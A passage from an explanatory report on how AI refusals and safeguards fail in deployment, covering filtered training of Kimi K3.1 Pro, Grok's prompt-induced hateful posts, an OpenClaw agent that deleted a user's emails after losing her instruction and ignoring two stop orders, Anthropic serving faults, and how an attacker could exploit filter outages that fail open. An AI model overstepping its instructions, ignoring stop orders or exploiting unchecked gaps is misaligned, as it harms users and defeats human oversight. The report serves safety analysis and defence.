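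A company that keeps its model on its own servers could make use of this weakness by training the model without hazardous biology and connecting it to a restricted library only when an approved scientist is using the model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, applied filtering to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes it as an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-weight class. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises, and tried to preserve general programming ability.

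On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous Kimi model scored 33%. Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's gain over the previous model.

The most likely explanation is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep. A model that can find bugs in order to fix them can often also find ones to exploit. If Kimi K3.1 Pro lost its refusals, it would still be much better at hacking than its predecessor.

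## Case reports and disclosures from deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far tested a model by itself. Customers use the model inside a product, where other software assembles the instructions, shortens long conversations, chooses a server and calls the filters. This software fails too, and some details of a few failures since 2025 have become public. Only one of the three main cases here includes a statement from the company that its system had failed to refuse.

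### Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated some of the code around Grok and brought back old instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also posted instructions for harming a particular man, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*.

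Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. Staff noticed the posts on the morning of July 8 and searched for the cause partly by ablating lines of text rather than parts of a network. They blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said the instruction about tone and context had led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

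xAI mentioned no change to the model's weights. If there was none, Grok still had its trained refusals, and a few sentences of added text were enough to override them. Arditi and colleagues had found the reverse in Llama-2, where the system prompt helped the model refuse.

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m., so Grok stayed online for roughly three hours or more after staff noticed the problem. xAI then removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new system prompt. Gizmodo reported that xAI also ran simulations to check whether the behaviour would recur.

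Journalists pointed to another possible cause, a rewritten public prompt that xAI had uploaded on July 6. It told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could support them. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) connects the outburst with that edit and with Grok's training. The timing fits xAI's explanation slightly better, because the crisis came within a day of the later change, but both could have contributed. xAI published no results from its ablations, so outsiders can't tell how much each line mattered.

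This was at least the third time in a year that xAI had blamed a change to Grok's instructions. In February, an employee made an unapproved edit that briefly kept Grok from using sources critical of Musk and President Trump. In May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" after somebody changed the prompt without authorisation (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, 2025). Neither case was a reported loss of refusals, but xAI's response to the second is relevant. xAI admitted that the edit had bypassed its code review. Cheddar reported that xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

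The July failure came less than eight weeks later. The new checks targeted employees editing the prompt, but the July instructions came in a software update. Publishing a prompt also doesn't help much if other code can add text to it.

xAI has continued to use the prompt for repairs. Later in July, Grok 4 was answering a question about its surname by searching the web, where it found the "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's. xAI dealt with both problems by editing the prompt, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. A repair of this kind lasts only as long as the prompt does, so an engineer who later loses or replaces the prompt could bring the old behaviour back.

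In August, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) described a refusal test with thousands of harmful queries in six languages. To catch a failure like the one in July, xAI would have to run such a test on the whole bot after every change to its instructions, and include the hostile threads that the bot replies to.

### An email agent that lost its instruction

OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a language model act through a person's accounts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails. She twice told it to stop, in different words, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

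A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When the window fills up, an agent program may replace the earlier material with a shorter version, a step called *compaction*. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026). That inbox was evidently too small to trigger compaction.

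Compaction could explain the loss of the original instruction, but it probably doesn't explain everything, because the orders to stop were new. Yue also said she had earlier deleted all the instructions she could find for the agent to be proactive, and might have missed one.

This case is relevant because an instruction was working as a safeguard and the system failed open without it. However, the agent had not refused anything, and deleting email isn't the kind of harmful request that models learn to decline. Nguyen and Lin's experiments on compressed requests measured a different process, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

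Afterwards the agent said it would make the rule permanent. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that it wrote the rule to a memory file, which survives compaction. This is an improvement, because a rule left in the conversation can be lost each time the conversation is shortened. If each shortening independently had a 95% chance of preserving the rule, the rule would have only a 36% chance of surviving twenty of them. But the model still has to follow a rule in a memory file, and this one had just ignored two direct orders. A safer design would put the check in ordinary software, for example by letting the agent read email but not delete it until the user presses a button, so that an unapproved deletion would fail even if the agent had lost its instruction.

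### Serving faults at Anthropic

A company can also damage a model's answers without changing its weights or instructions. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three faults in the systems that run Claude.

| Fault | What went wrong | Reported extent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected the routing |
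| Corrupted output | A faulty setting made unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Three models, for between four days and just over a week | Reversed the change and added tests for unexpected characters |
| Token selection | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration | Confirmed in Haiku 3.5, suspected in two other models | Reversed the change and switched to an exact calculation |

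The third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic added a workaround because its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025, engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, which then began to affect answers.

Anthropic reported worse answers but did not report lost refusals, and it gave no refusal rates for the affected servers. The third fault could in principle have weakened refusals, because safety training strongly affects the first few tokens of a response. In an invented example, a model about to answer a harmful request gives "I" (as in "I can't help") a probability of 90%, "Sorry" 6% and "Sure" 4%. If the software drops "I" and rescales the rest, "Sorry" rises to 60% and "Sure" to 40%. A compliant opening is now ten times as likely, although the model itself has not changed.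 Nobody has reported that this happened to Claude.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. The routing fault began on August 5, and complaints led to an investigation in late August. *Model output quality* (2025), a page on Anthropic's status site, listed the incident as resolved on September 17. Anthropic's usual checks, which include safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, had not revealed the problem. Anthropic explained that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, that the evaluations were noisy, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to conflict.

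The routing fault would have been especially hard to see in an average. Once a user's request had reached the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so a few people got much worse service than the overall figures showed. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. The same approach would suit refusals, since a test on a correctly configured server can't detect a fault on another.

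### Failures that nobody reports

Grok's failure was public from the first post, and it lasted 16 hours. Yue was watching her agent when it failed. The Anthropic faults were much less obvious and lasted for weeks, even though many customers complained. A fault that weakened only refusals might last even longer, because most users never make a harmful request and those who do have little reason to report that it worked.

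Publicity also depends on who is involved. Yue works on AI safety at Meta, and for one day in February she was the most talked-about person at the company, according to Fortune (2026). If an accountant had lost the same emails, the incident would probably have gone unreported. Even for Yue's case, the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1542* (2026), lists only one press report and dates from almost four months after the event. Accounts of the damage also differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says hundreds of emails were lost, and the database describes an attempt to delete them.

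All the explanations come from the people responsible for the systems. They had the best access to the evidence, but xAI and Anthropic had reputations to protect, and no outsider has repeated their investigations.

There is also no count of the changes and failures that did no harm. Three bad changes to Grok's instructions in 2025 would be a failure rate of 10% if xAI made 30 changes that year, but 0.1% if it made 3,000. Case reports can therefore show that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes how, but not how often.

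### When a filter doesn't answer

Filter outages can pass unnoticed. Google's Model Armor filter checks requests to Gemini models and the answers they produce. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the check and continues if the filter is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Some configuration mistakes, such as naming a filter template that doesn't exist in the region, produce an error instead.

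The same filter, Model Armor, can fail closed when developers use it through LiteLLM, a program that passes requests between applications and models. By default, LiteLLM rejects a request if Model Armor returns an error, though developers can change this, according to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*. It also blocks attachments that are too large to scan. A customer who knows only that an application uses Model Armor therefore doesn't know what happens to requests during an outage.

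How much this matters depends on whether an attacker can find or cause the outage. Suppose the model answers a share $m$ of harmful requests, the filter misses a share $q$ of those, and the filter is down for a share $d$ of the time. If the system fails open and the failures are independent, the share of harmful requests that succeed is

$$m\,[(1-d)\,q + d].$$

With $m$ and $q$ both at 5% and the filter down 0.1% of the time, this comes to 0.255%, compared with 0.25% for a filter that never goes down, so failing open barely raises the average success rate. But somebody who sends requests only during an outage succeeds 5% of the time, twenty times the rate when the filter is running. Failing closed removes that opportunity, but nobody gets an answer for about 43 minutes a month.

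A service can also fall back to a more limited mode. It might pass requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic does when a classifier flags a biology question sent to Fable 5, or it might keep answering questions but stop an agent from sending emails or running code. This would suit many products better than shutting down completely, but the limited mode needs safeguards that don't depend on the broken filter.

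Google's platform ignores its built-in safety filters when a developer sets up Model Armor separately for each request, so the developer loses a backup. With project-wide settings, Model Armor and the built-in filters can both run, and the stricter result applies. One could then keep working if the other failed, although Google doesn't say what happens in that case. By default, the project-wide settings only inspect requests and don't block them, so a developer could turn Model Armor on and still get no protection from it.

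Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that an answer can arrive normally even if the filter never checked it, and advises developers to record skipped checks separately from requests that passed. A smaller gap can occur when an application displays an answer as the model writes it. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* warns that unsafe text may then appear briefly before the filter cuts it off.

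Excessive refusal is much easier to notice. *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded with "I'm sorry..."* (He, 2026), an April 2026 post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a model that had been working fine but began refusing even the message "hi", with no change to the code or the system prompt. The cause is unknown, and a single post is weak evidence of a wider problem. But users soon complain about a system that refuses everyone, while a system that has stopped screening appears to work well. Companies that rely on complaints to find failures will therefore tend to find the harmless ones first.

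Developers can check how much a system's refusals depend on its filter by disconnecting the filter in a test system and sending the usual list of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues ran a similar test when they compared Llama-2 with and without its system prompt. They found a large difference, which they could not have seen from the complete system's refusal rate.

### What developers disclose about modified models

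Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters and the system prompt, so it matters how the model behaves after people modify it. Developers have published very little about this. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, one from each organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests in which the developer had tampered with the model. None mentioned training to resist tampering, or a staged release.

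Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have run tests without publishing them. The review also doesn't cover models released in 2026. In the gpt-oss tests, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for misuse in biology and hacking, then compared its abilities with those of other models. This helps estimate how dangerous the model could become once its refusals are gone, but not how easily it would lose them.

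*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a stricter standard. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. GLM-4.5 was among the nine model families for which Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests.

Under the framework, a developer should fine-tune a frontier model adversarially before releasing the weights and measure the worst it can then do. The analysis should also cover other changes, including pruning, quantization, merging and direct edits to the model. Full release is appropriate only if the remaining risk is acceptable for the modified versions as well as the original. Tse and colleagues recommend restricted or staged access for models in a middle category and suspending release for the most dangerous.

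Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or release method. This is sensible because compression and fine-tuning affect refusals unpredictably. But many of those changes happen after release, when somebody else has the model. They accept that the companies that adapt and host models need their own checks, and that it remains unsettled who is responsible for harmful modifications.

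The framework cites Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as its example of a staged release. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more users got access, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework describes this order but not how well GLM-5.3's refusals withstood tampering, so outsiders can't use it to judge the model. The framework also relies on overall judgment instead of a fixed pass mark, which gives developers considerable freedom to decide that their own models are safe enough.

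The framework requires only simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier. This is reasonable for catastrophic misuse, since a weak model adds little to what people can already do. It is less suitable for accidental loss of refusals, because the small models that companies compress and fine-tune for everyday products would get the lightest testing. Some of the largest losses in Kadadekar's study were in a model with about a billion weights.
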